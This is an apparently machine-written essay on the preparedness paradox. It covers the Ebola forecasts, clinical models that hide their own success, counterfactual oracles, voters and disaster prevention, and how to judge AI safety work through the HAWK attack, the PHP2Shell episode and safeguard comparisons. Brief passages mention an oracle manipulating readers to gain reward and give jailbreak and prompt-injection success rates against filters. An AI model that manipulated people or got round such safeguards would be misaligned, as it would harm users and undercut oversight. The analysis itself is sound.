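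The forecast was so high because it assumed cases would keep doubling at the same rate. The two countries had reported 2,914 cases by the end of August, and the total was doubling about every 20 days. Seven more doublings by 20 January give roughly 400,000 cases. A doubling time of 25 days would give about 150,000, so even a modest slowdown, whatever its cause, would eliminate most of the predicted cases. The team acknowledged that it might be better to project only about three months ahead, but they had projected nearly five.

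### How much of the gap did the response explain?

Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, tried to answer this question for Liberia. The original model had predicted about 23,000 reported cases there by 31 October without further action, and the country reported 6,525. They estimated that isolating patients had prevented 9,097 cases, about 55% of the difference.

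To get this figure, they adjusted the model until it matched the real case counts. The best match had 20% of patients in treatment units, 35% in community care or similar settings with safe burials, and 45% at home without effective isolation. They then reran the model with every patient in the last group. The percentages therefore came from fitting the model to the case counts, not from counting the patients in each group. The model also included no other cause of a slowdown, so the estimated effect of isolation and safe burials would include any slowdown that something else had caused. Although Meltzer had led the original forecast, this estimate still leaves nearly half the gap unexplained.

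The timing suggests that foreign aid explains less of the epidemic's decline than CDC's modellers thought. Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019) estimated how many people each patient was infecting, week by week. In Liberia the number had dropped below one by about the third week of September, before CDC published its forecast, and it stayed there. American soldiers later built 11 treatment units in Liberia, which treated a total of 28 patients, according to a New York Times report covered by Stars and Stripes. Nine of the units never had a patient. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* found that transmission fell between August and December in all nine of the worst-hit districts, though most of them were short of beds. Other help, such as safe burials and advice to the public, could have started working sooner than the new treatment units.

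Perhaps the Ebola epidemic would have slowed anyway. Chowell's team found that in the Guinean district where it probably began, growth had become slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large intervention. Ebola spreads by close contact, and more than 70% of infections may have come from family or extended family, so the virus could quickly run out of nearby people to infect.

Uekermann and colleagues tested one version of this idea, in which the virus infects a small group at very high risk and then spreads poorly among everyone else. Their model matched total cases well only if the high-risk group faced more than 1,000 times the normal risk and accounted for nearly half of all cases. Health workers, the obvious candidates, faced about 100 times the normal risk and accounted for less than a tenth of cases. They concluded that changes in behaviour and other interventions had probably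 played a major role. They favour the explanation that people became more careful once they had seen Ebola in their own community, because local outbreaks often stopped after about 100 days.

The CDC's forecast assumed that people would not change their behaviour. Meltzer told Popular Science, "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong." The assumption makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, but also less useful. A government deciding whether to send aid needed to know what would happen if West Africans protected themselves and no more aid came, but the forecast did not include that figure. The estimate that lockdowns saved 3.1 million lives in Europe has the same weakness.

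Aaron King, a researcher at the University of Michigan, accused the modellers of crying wolf and said that such errors damage the public's trust in public health. He also objected that some modellers had fitted smooth curves to the running total of cases. A counting error made in March stays in the total in April and May, so the curve seems to fit better than it should. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2015), King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues tested the method on simulated epidemics whose true rate of spread they knew. Ranges that should have contained the true rate 99% of the time contained it only about 25% of the time.

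Meltzer told the critics, "I am not sorry". The forecast may well have done good. Chowell and colleagues think that dire early estimates probably prompted the strong international response, and *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, reports that ten countries had given about $2.2 billion by March 2015. But an exaggerated number can raise money as well as an accurate one, so the response helps justify publishing the forecast but doesn't show that it was right.

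The forecast of what would happen with action ought to be easier to judge. Meltzer and colleagues quote an assessment that it closely matched what happened once the response took effect. But the forecast depended on isolating 70% of patients, and the later estimate for Liberia was only 55%, at a time when the epidemic there was already shrinking. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* (Shaman, Yang and Kandula, 2014) also made pairs of forecasts for Liberia, one assuming no change and the other assuming better control. Both were too high, and the forecasters can't explain the second error by saying that people acted, because that forecast already assumed better control.

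Forecasts over shorter periods did better. About two weeks after its data ended, CDC's model was within a tenth of the reported cases in each country. The WHO projected only as far as early November and expected about 21,000 cases, when there were roughly 13,000. People had less time to change their behavior, and errors in the growth rate had less time to multiply.

### Clinical models that hide their own success

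Hospitals face the same problem with thousands of patients a year, so it is possible to measure how much a warning changes the outcome. Many use statistical models to estimate a patient's risk of an event such as a heart attack, so that doctors can treat those at highest risk.

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of a heart attack. Without treatment, 30 of them would have one. Their doctors respond to the warning by prescribing a drug that halves the risk, so only 15 do. The model then appears to have predicted twice the actual risk. If the hospital retrains it on the new records, it will give similar patients a 15% risk. Doctors who treat only patients above 20% will stop prescribing them the drug, and 30 of the next 100 such patients will have heart attacks.

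Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh described this danger in a 2019 paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. It could already affect a score that the Scottish health service uses to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024) points out that family doctors see the previous version of the score and may act on it. If they prevent some admissions, a new version trained on recent records will underestimate the risk for the patients they helped.

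A model can also lose accuracy because it really has become worse. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) notes that patients get older and treatments improve. A hospital therefore can't assume that every drop in accuracy is a sign of success.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues called forecasting that changes what it forecasts "performative prediction", and studied whether a model's predictions eventually stop changing if it is repeatedly retrained. In the heart attack example they never do. A prediction of 30% leads to treatment, which lowers the rate to 15%. Retrained on that rate, the model predicts 15%, so patients go untreated and the rate returns to 30%.

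The prediction would settle if doctors responded more gradually. Suppose they treat everyone at a predicted risk of 30%, two-thirds of patients at 20%, half at 15%, and so on in proportion. Retraining then brings the prediction to 20%. Of 100 such patients, doctors treat about 67, who have 10 heart attacks, and leave 33 untreated, who have another 10. The prediction is now accurate, but five more people have heart attacks than if the model had kept predicting 30% and doctors had treated everyone.

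An accurate model can even do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its dying patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves treatment for the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, and the model's predictions of who will die first become even more accurate.

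The same team proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has made no useful difference. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, 30% have the event, and likewise for every other risk level. If the model stays calibrated, the doctors either treated the same patients as before or changed the treatment only where it had no effect. A model that changes outcomes must therefore become miscalibrated, but miscalibration alone doesn't show whether patients did better or worse.

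Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend judging a model by what happens to patients. The best test is a trial in which investigators randomly choose which doctors have access to the model, then compare the two groups' patients. This is better than comparing results before and after the hospital adopts the model, because other things may have changed in the meantime.

### Withholding some warnings at random

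Such a trial shows whether the model helps, but not necessarily whether 30% was the right figure for an untreated patient. Doctors always leave some patients untreated, but those patients are a poor test of the figure, because doctors tend to skip treatment for people who look healthier than their scores suggest. Similarly, governments are more likely to ignore the warnings that seem weakest.

A hospital can score a warning by withholding it for a randomly chosen group of patients. Suppose a computer hides the warning for a random 10% of 1,000 patients with a forecast heart attack risk of 30%, and that patients get the drug only if their doctor sees a warning. About 100 patients go untreated and have about 30 heart attacks. The other 900 get the drug and have about 135, or 15%. Because the groups were chosen at random, the hospital can score the 30% forecast on the untreated patients and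 the 15% forecast on the treated ones.

The hospital can withhold warnings at different rates, as long as it knows those rates. It might withhold 10% of warnings about moderate risks and only 2% of those about severe ones. Patients at severe risk would then be underrepresented among the withheld cases, so the hospital divides each score by the patient's chance of having their warning withheld. A moderate case counts 10 times and a severe one 50 times. The average is then correct in the long run, but a few severe cases can change it a lot.

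In this example, hiding 100 warnings causes about 15 extra heart attacks and still leaves the result uncertain by about nine percentage points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to three points would take about 900 hidden warnings and cause about 135 extra heart attacks. Doctors can justify withholding a treatment while nobody knows whether it works, but doing so is much harder to defend once they know it does.

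### An oracle whose warnings sometimes go unread

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply random withholding to an oracle, a possible future AI that only answers questions. Their main worry is that a very capable oracle might manipulate its readers to get a higher reward. A simpler problem is that an oracle rewarded for accuracy would lose reward whenever people heeded its warnings.

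In their "counterfactual oracle", a random device occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward at all:

reward = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 if it didn't, and S is a score that compares the answer o with the true result F. The oracle can score only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen in that case. If the town would do nothing about the levee without a warning, the oracle would answer 80%. The town would usually read this and repair the levee, and the oracle's score would not suffer when no flood came.

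Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. After training, the network's error fell to zero for the forecasts nobody read, but not for the ones people read. Anyone who checked only the forecasts people read would have thought the network predicted poorly.

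The method has practical limits. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if the device erases one in 100, the oracle learns from only about one question in every 100. The automatic system must also be able to check the answer, which rules out vague questions. After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because if the first oracle predicts that they will, it may describe a world in which people have read the second one's warning.

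People can still act when one warning goes unread. In 2014 the WHO and the doctors treating patients in West Africa would have raised the alarm even without CDC's forecast. An oracle in CDC's place would therefore have predicted an epidemic in which people heard those other warnings. That is a more realistic counterfactual than one in which nobody changes their behaviour, but it doesn't show how bad the disease would be if people did nothing.

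Other designs avoid real erasures. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an oracle for which the erasures happen only in the imaginary world the AI uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI how likely an event is on the assumption that someone deletes its answer immediately, or that people take a particular precaution. Neither design requires withholding a warning from anyone, but as a result no real outcome tests whether the AI is right about a world without one. The 2025 paper also warns that the probability is undefined if the assumption contradicts what the AI has learned about the world. The probability of an event given an assumption is the probability of both divided by the probability of the assumption. If the assumption is impossible, this means dividing zero by zero, and any answer would look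 as good as any other.

### When withholding would cost too much

If a disaster would kill a million people, and acting on a warning cuts its chance of happening from 80% to 10%, erasing 1% of such warnings would add 0.01 × 0.7 × 1,000,000, or 7,000, expected deaths per warning. Only one warning in 100 would be erased on average, so each score would add 700,000 expected deaths. A single score would also provide very little evidence. If the disaster happened, that would only double the odds in favour of a forecaster who had said 80% over one who had said 40%. No government could defend this, and for most catastrophes there will never be 100 similar warnings to choose from.

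Programmers testing for the millennium bug could leave a spare copy of a system unrepaired, but nobody can do this with a country or an epidemic. Forecasters can make a claim about what would happen without action easier to check by breaking it into parts. The Ebola forecast depended on how fast cases were doubling, how many cases officials were missing, how far isolation reduced transmission, and whether people would become more careful. Investigators could have tested each of these separately, some within weeks. A forecaster who gets most of them right deserves more trust on the final number, though small errors in the parts can add up to a large one, as the difference between 20 and 25 days shows.

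It also helps to write down in advance what counts as action. CDC could have published separate forecasts for no aid and no change in behaviour, for people protecting themselves without more aid, and for a full response. Each forecast would have needed a measure that someone could check later, such as the share of patients in isolation or of burials that were safe. Districts received help at different times, so some might have come close enough to the second case to test it. Aid workers would have had to keep those records during an epidemic, when many clinics were struggling to count their patients.

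## Do voters and organisations punish successful prevention?

The preparedness paradox also leads to two predictions about behaviour. If people judge a danger by the harm they saw, they will give little credit to officials who kept them safe, and officials who know this will neglect prevention. Researchers can test both predictions using American elections, because the federal government records its disaster spending in each county.

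### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared this spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. They compared each of about 3,100 counties with itself across elections, so that its usual party loyalties would not distort the result.

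Voters rewarded disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Nationally, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending did not detectably win votes or clearly lose them, so voters seem to have ignored prevention more than they punished it.

The government spent accordingly. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent one cent, or five cents including grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism.

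Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness by checking whether counties that received more preparedness spending later suffered less damage. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Measures such as flood barriers last longer than one cycle. Allowing 6% a year for wear and 4% for interest, a dollar of preparedness saves about $15 in total.

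The $15 estimate is imprecise. Its statistical margin of error alone runs from about $3 to about $27. It is also an average, and the next project would probably save less, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But even $3 saved per dollar spent would be a good return, and voters gave no credit for it.

The same data suggest that voters fail to reward preparedness only partly because they can't see a flood that didn't happen. Voters also failed to reward relief spent on shared purposes such as clearing debris, which anyone can see, and rewarded only payments to individuals. Preparedness may therefore have earned no votes partly because hardly anyone received a payment. The study can't separate the two explanations, since only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals. Voters did not reward earlier preparedness even when a disaster later struck and the work could have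 reduced the damage.

### Rational reasons to distrust prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show that fully rational voters could behave in much the same way. In their mathematical model, voters see how much a politician spends on prevention but don't know how likely the disaster is or whether the politician is honest. Corrupt politicians can profit from prevention, so they want to spend on it even when it isn't needed.

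A simplified version shows how this leads to suspicion. Suppose 20 of every 100 mayors are corrupt, and half of all towns need a new levee. Honest mayors build one only if the town needs it, while corrupt mayors always build. Of every 100 mayors, 40 honest and 20 corrupt ones build, so a mayor who builds has a one in three chance of being corrupt, compared with one in five for an unknown challenger. Voters who want an honest mayor should therefore replace any mayor who builds, even though most of the levees were needed. Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs will then stop building levees their towns need.

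If the river rises before the election and the levee holds, voters learn that the town needed it. The chance that the mayor is corrupt then falls back to one in five, because any mayor would have built a levee in a town that needed one. If the river stays low, voters still suspect the mayor. In Gailmard and Patty's full model, voters know that their leaders spend too little on prevention, re-elect them at very high rates anyway, and would punish anyone who spent more.

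In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), Andrews, Delton and Kline tested part of this reasoning in a laboratory game played for real money. Leaders knew the cost of preventing a simulated disaster and could exaggerate it to the other players, who decided how much to contribute. When leaders could profit from excess contributions, the other players trusted them less and contributed less. In UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Andrews describes a mayor in Oklahoma who asked for prevention funds, gave few details, and then embezzled $4 million. Andrews suspects that people would have more trust in officials who committed the money to a definite plan in advance.

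People may also doubt that prevention works. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) asked people in southern Malawi, which has severe floods almost every year, to choose between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. They were told whether each candidate had tried to prepare for the flood or to provide relief, and whether the effort had worked. People gave more credit for attempts at relief than for attempts at preparedness, but they valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. They apparently expected attempts at preparedness to be less likely to work. Hartmann found no sign that this pessimism came from fear of corruption.

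Malawian voters are therefore willing to reward successful prevention if someone tells them it succeeded. In actual elections, voters rarely have that information. The respondents were also judging candidates after a flood, when the danger was clear.

### Voters who know about the spending

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that voters do value prevention. In 2021 the researchers asked 2,932 American adults whether the government should give priority to preventing disasters or to relief afterwards. Of these, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

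The researchers also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Both kinds of spending increased support compared with a governor who had not increased spending, but the gain was 3.3 times as large for prevention as for relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

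Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 measures on disaster prevention that American state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because there were only 11 measures and some of the votes came shortly after a disaster.

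These results contradict the election data less than they seem to. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes but didn't ask people what they wanted. Voters can't reward spending they haven't heard of, and a governor is more likely to appear on the news for handing out relief after a hurricane than for strengthening a culvert. Survey respondents, however, all knew how much the governor had spent and on what.

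Politicians may also misjudge the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that Americans were equally interested in preparedness and relief. But legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Politicians who believe this have little reason to advertise a prevention programme, so they never find out that it would have been popular.

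Living through disasters does not seem to make people keener on preparing for them. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a survey by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, which found that people in hurricane zones and fire-prone parts of California were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people elsewhere.

None of these surveys tests the preparedness paradox directly. Gilens and colleagues asked whether people would reward a governor for spending money on prevention, without telling them what happened next. Researchers could test the paradox directly by telling some people that a governor had strengthened the levees and others that the governor had done nothing, and telling both groups that no flood damage followed. If the governor who strengthened the levees got no more credit than the one who did nothing, or got less because of the cost,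 that would show that the paradox affects how people judge politicians. For now, the evidence shows that Americans like prevention in principle but don't visibly reward presidents for it.

### When overspending is the safer choice

Officials sometimes have the opposite incentive. Quiggin argues that during the millennium bug scare, anyone who recommended a full repair programme was almost certain to escape blame. If nothing went wrong, they could credit the repairs. Anyone who recommended fixing faults only after they appeared would have gained little by being right and risked blame for any breakdown in January 2000, even one with a different cause.

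The threat of lawsuits made this imbalance worse. American juries have little sympathy for organisations that knowingly ignore a small risk. The bug was easy to explain to a jury, and an organisation that spent enough could fix it completely, except in embedded chips. Nobody faced a lawsuit for spending too much. Quiggin thinks the threat of lawsuits helps to explain why the panic was largely confined to English-speaking countries, whose legal systems rely more on them. Sweden is an exception, since it has neither the language nor the legal tradition but spent more per telephone line than any other country in the international centre's index.

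Once a programme is under way, people inside it who doubt the danger have reason to keep quiet. Stuart Umpleby, a management researcher at George Washington University, describes a manager who ran a large British project on the bug but expected the bug to have little effect. The manager did not tell the company's leaders, because the project needed their support to get changes made. Umpleby also describes middle managers who signed a contract to repair six of their ten systems and then reported that 60% of the work was done. Executives could therefore overestimate both the danger and the progress of repairs.

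The spending and public statements of the people in charge are therefore poor evidence of how serious a danger was. The project manager's private remarks to friends would be better evidence.

Quiggin suggests giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did. Its "devil's advocate" collected evidence against people whom others had proposed as saints. Pope John Paul II abolished the post in 1983 and went on to create more saints than all the popes since the 16th century put together. (Quiggin doubts that official sceptics would have stopped the excess spending on the bug, but thinks they might have reduced it.)

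### Which incentive wins

Officials have the most reason to neglect prevention when a disaster will probably come after they leave office, when people will blame it on nature, and when handing out relief will win them gratitude. For example, a mayor who serves for four years has only about a 4% chance of facing a once-in-a-century flood in that time.

Officials and managers have most reason to overspend on prevention when the danger is widely known, it will arrive while they are still in charge, and they would be personally blamed for a failure. A bank's head of computing in 1998 knew exactly when the year 2000 date change would test the bank's machines, and would be blamed if they failed while its rivals' kept working. Airport security after the attacks of September 2001 was similar, because passengers saw it every time they flew and another hijacking would have ended careers. Healy and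 Malhotra suggest that airport security may have received too much attention.

Officials also need the means to act. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that governments prepare for natural hazards when their leaders are motivated and the state is capable.

Voters' support for prevention can rise quickly after a disaster. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, mostly for levees in the Central Valley. Support was even higher in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect. Experts had called the valley's flood defences a "ticking time bomb" before Katrina, but the state did not act on a large scale until voters had seen another city flood.

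Public concern often fades before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a project to improve the city's levees. It was due to finish in 1978, but officials postponed that to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were still unfinished when Katrina arrived. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named them as their top concern. The two questions were worded differently, but that can hardly explain so large a fall.

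Even a programme that people value can lose its funding. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under a scheme called Project Impact, and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in these places than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. This suggests that voters may reward prevention they can see, although other differences between the places could explain the gain. The next administration cancelled the scheme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. Observers credited Project Impact with helping to limit the damage.

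### The levee effect

Successful prevention can also increase the danger. The levee effect, in which protection encourages people to build on a floodplain, is an example.

Suppose a river floods once every ten years on average and does $10 million of damage each time, or $1 million a year. The town builds a levee that stops everything except a once-in-a-century flood, and average damage drops to $100,000 a year. Developers then build houses on the protected land until it holds ten times as much property. A flood that overtops the levee now does $100 million of damage, and the average is back to $1 million a year. With twenty times as much property, the town would lose twice as much a year on average as it did before the levee.

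Residents have little chance to notice this, because about three-quarters of those who live behind the levee for 30 years will never see a flood. Between 1992 and 1997, only 20% to 27% of American households in areas at high risk of flooding had flood insurance, according to figures that Healy and Malhotra cite.

Building behind a levee can make sense, since people may get many decades of use from the land. It is a mistake when they treat a 1% risk as zero or expect other taxpayers to cover the loss.

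The levee effect also makes it harder to judge afterwards what the levee achieved. When protection fails and a harm returns, the size of the harm is usually some guide to what the protection was preventing. But the $100 million flood doesn't show that the levee had been saving the town $100 million every ten years, because most of the houses would not have been there without the levee.

### False alarms and trust

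Critics accused the Ebola modellers of crying wolf, and others now accuse people who warn about AI of the same thing. These critics fear that people who hear too many false warnings will ignore a true one.

Tornadoes provide some of the best evidence on this, because American forecasters issue many warnings and can check afterwards whether a tornado formed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, note that earlier research had found little evidence that false alarms make people less responsive. They compared areas of the United States and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, was higher.

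The comparison can't rule out every other difference between those areas, and how the effect would work is unclear. People disagree widely about what counts as a false alarm. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicts how its residents respond to warnings, but not how many false alarms they believe they have had. Perhaps people learn from their neighbours to ignore warnings, without keeping count themselves.

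Taking shelter from a tornado doesn't stop it, so if no tornado comes after a warning, the forecast was wrong. But when people are warned of an epidemic or a computer fault, they can act to remove the danger. If they treat every quiet outcome as a false alarm, whoever gave the warning loses as much trust when the disaster was averted as when the warning was mistaken.

Suppose a health agency issues ten warnings. Five of the dangers are real, and the agency's measures stop all five. Half of its warnings were false alarms, but the public has seen ten warnings and no epidemics, so all ten look false. If people react to these apparent false alarms as they seem to react to false tornado warnings, too few will heed the agency's next warning.

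The agency could defend itself by publishing evidence from the five real cases, such as the infections it traced or an outbreak in a region that ignored the advice. Hartmann's experiment suggests this might help, because people became more willing to reward preparedness after repeatedly seeing it work. But an agency that had exaggerated would also have reason to publish its best cases, so someone outside the agency should choose which warnings to examine, and include those that were not followed by harm.

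## How would we know whether AI safety work has prevented anything?

AI companies are in a position much like that health agency's. They warn that their systems could help criminals or escape human control, and they add safeguards, which are any training, filter, access limit or monitoring meant to keep the systems from causing harm. Most of the worst things they warn about have not happened, and the companies choose which of their successes to publish. But unlike an epidemic or an earthquake, software can be copied, so people can attack an unprotected copy and see what happens.

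### A signature scheme that broke before anyone used it

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking that a message or software update comes from whoever claims to have sent it. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes now in use. The American standards agency NIST had been looking for such schemes since 2022, and in May 2026 it chose HAWK as one of nine candidates for its third round of review (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

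Two months later, HAWK was no longer viable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry, and Mythos did. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million.

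Nobody can dispute that the defect was real, because the attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version that HAWK's designers had issued as a challenge. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that an independent cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its publication, and that the designers withdrew HAWK some 12 hours after that. (They had known for longer, since Anthropic had shown them the attack in June.)

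What would have happened otherwise is much less clear. HAWK would have caused harm only if it had become a standard and come into wide use, and if an attacker had found the weakness before an honest researcher did. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, thinks HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard. But other people were already looking for weaknesses. In May, according to a message quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), NIST had named HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) separately refuted another of the scheme's security claims. Green also points out that the attack combines well-known tools, so someone else could have put them together, though nobody had in two rounds of expert review.

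The attack is also still too slow to break HAWK at larger key sizes. If the world had adopted HAWK and then discovered the weakness, users would have had to double the size of their keys or switch to another scheme. That would have been expensive, but it would not have immediately exposed everyone's secrets. The AI's work therefore saved NIST from spending more time on a weak candidate and may have saved many organisations a costly replacement, but it is weak evidence that anyone prevented an attack. Wetmore (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, that the evaluation process worked. That seems right, and it is also a reason not to give the model all the credit, since the search for flaws would have continued without it.

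### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, the non-profit PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Many experts expected a wave of break-ins. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services. The wave never came, and in December Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

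An outside audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. At the time, nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and PHP's engineers could not agree on a repair that would not break other software. Researchers later examined PHP again with AI tools. The security firm Calif reported on 11 August 2026 that the flaws were far more dangerous than anyone had realised, and OpenAI and two other security firms found the same flaws in their own audits. Since several teams found them in one year, attackers with similar tools would probably have found them before long.

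*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the PHP flaws to 17 October, four days before the patches came out. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that these attackers either found the flaws independently or stole the details. If they stole them, the repair effort itself enabled these early attacks.

Security researchers leave decoy servers open to attack to record what attackers do. By 26 October, decoys belonging to a laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on unrepaired decoys. Karimi had set up those decoys to be easy targets, so the break-ins show that the flaws could do harm, but not how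 often attacks would have worked on an ordinary server. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that a vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit".

At least one serious failure still occurred. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attacker, possibly linked to China, who searched for one manufacturer's firewalls, found about 19,000 exposed to the internet, and narrowed them down to 240 targets. On 25 October the attacker gained complete control of 25 servers, using custom software that AI had apparently helped to write. Three of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the US government.

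The best evidence about whether the repairs prevented a disaster comes from the servers that did not get them. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions of PHP too old to receive the repair, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get it. If only the repairs had prevented mass break-ins, attackers should have taken over thousands of unrepaired servers within days. By the end of October, nobody had reported break-ins on that scale. The flaws were hard to exploit, which probably explains the lack of reported mass break-ins more than the repairs do.

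A flaw in WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, was easier to attack. Researchers at Searchlight Cyber had found it with AI, and WordPress released a repair on 17 July 2026. Attackers studied the repair to work out what it fixed. The first probe reached the decoys described in ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* the next morning, and mass attacks followed within 48 hours of the repair. Searchlight Cyber notes that many sites had updated automatically but millions remained vulnerable. Because attackers moved so quickly, the automatic updates very probably prevented many break-ins. The PHP repairs deserve less credit for the first week or two, when unrepaired servers mostly escaped anyway.

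This comparison is imperfect because the largest web hosts received the PHP repairs early, which removed many of the most valuable targets and may have made attackers less willing to work on a difficult attack. Whittaker thinks the secrecy beforehand probably prevented some break-ins and that everyone was also lucky. The repairs may still prove much more useful. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has a method, which it has not released, that works on servers with ordinary settings. If criminals develop one as good, what happens to the unrepaired servers will show what the repairs were preventing.

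### The same model with and without its safeguards

With HAWK and PHP, people used AI to find flaws in other software. A safeguard on an AI system is easier to test, because its developer can run the same model with and without it. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters that check questions and answers for help with dangerous weapons. Without the filters, 86% of 10,000 computer-written attempts to trick the model succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, included similar comparisons in 2026. Some of these comparisons measure how often instructions hidden in a web page can hijack a model using a browser. The added safeguards generally reduce the success rate but don't bring it to zero.

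These are excellent comparison groups, because the two versions differ only in the safeguard. Nobody could say that of Italy and the United States before the millennium bug, or of Sweden and Norway during COVID-19. But the tests count successful tricks, and a successful trick in a test hurts nobody. To estimate the harm prevented in the world, an investigator needs several more numbers:

harm prevented = people who try × fall in their success rate × share who can't get the help elsewhere × share who would have gone on to do harm

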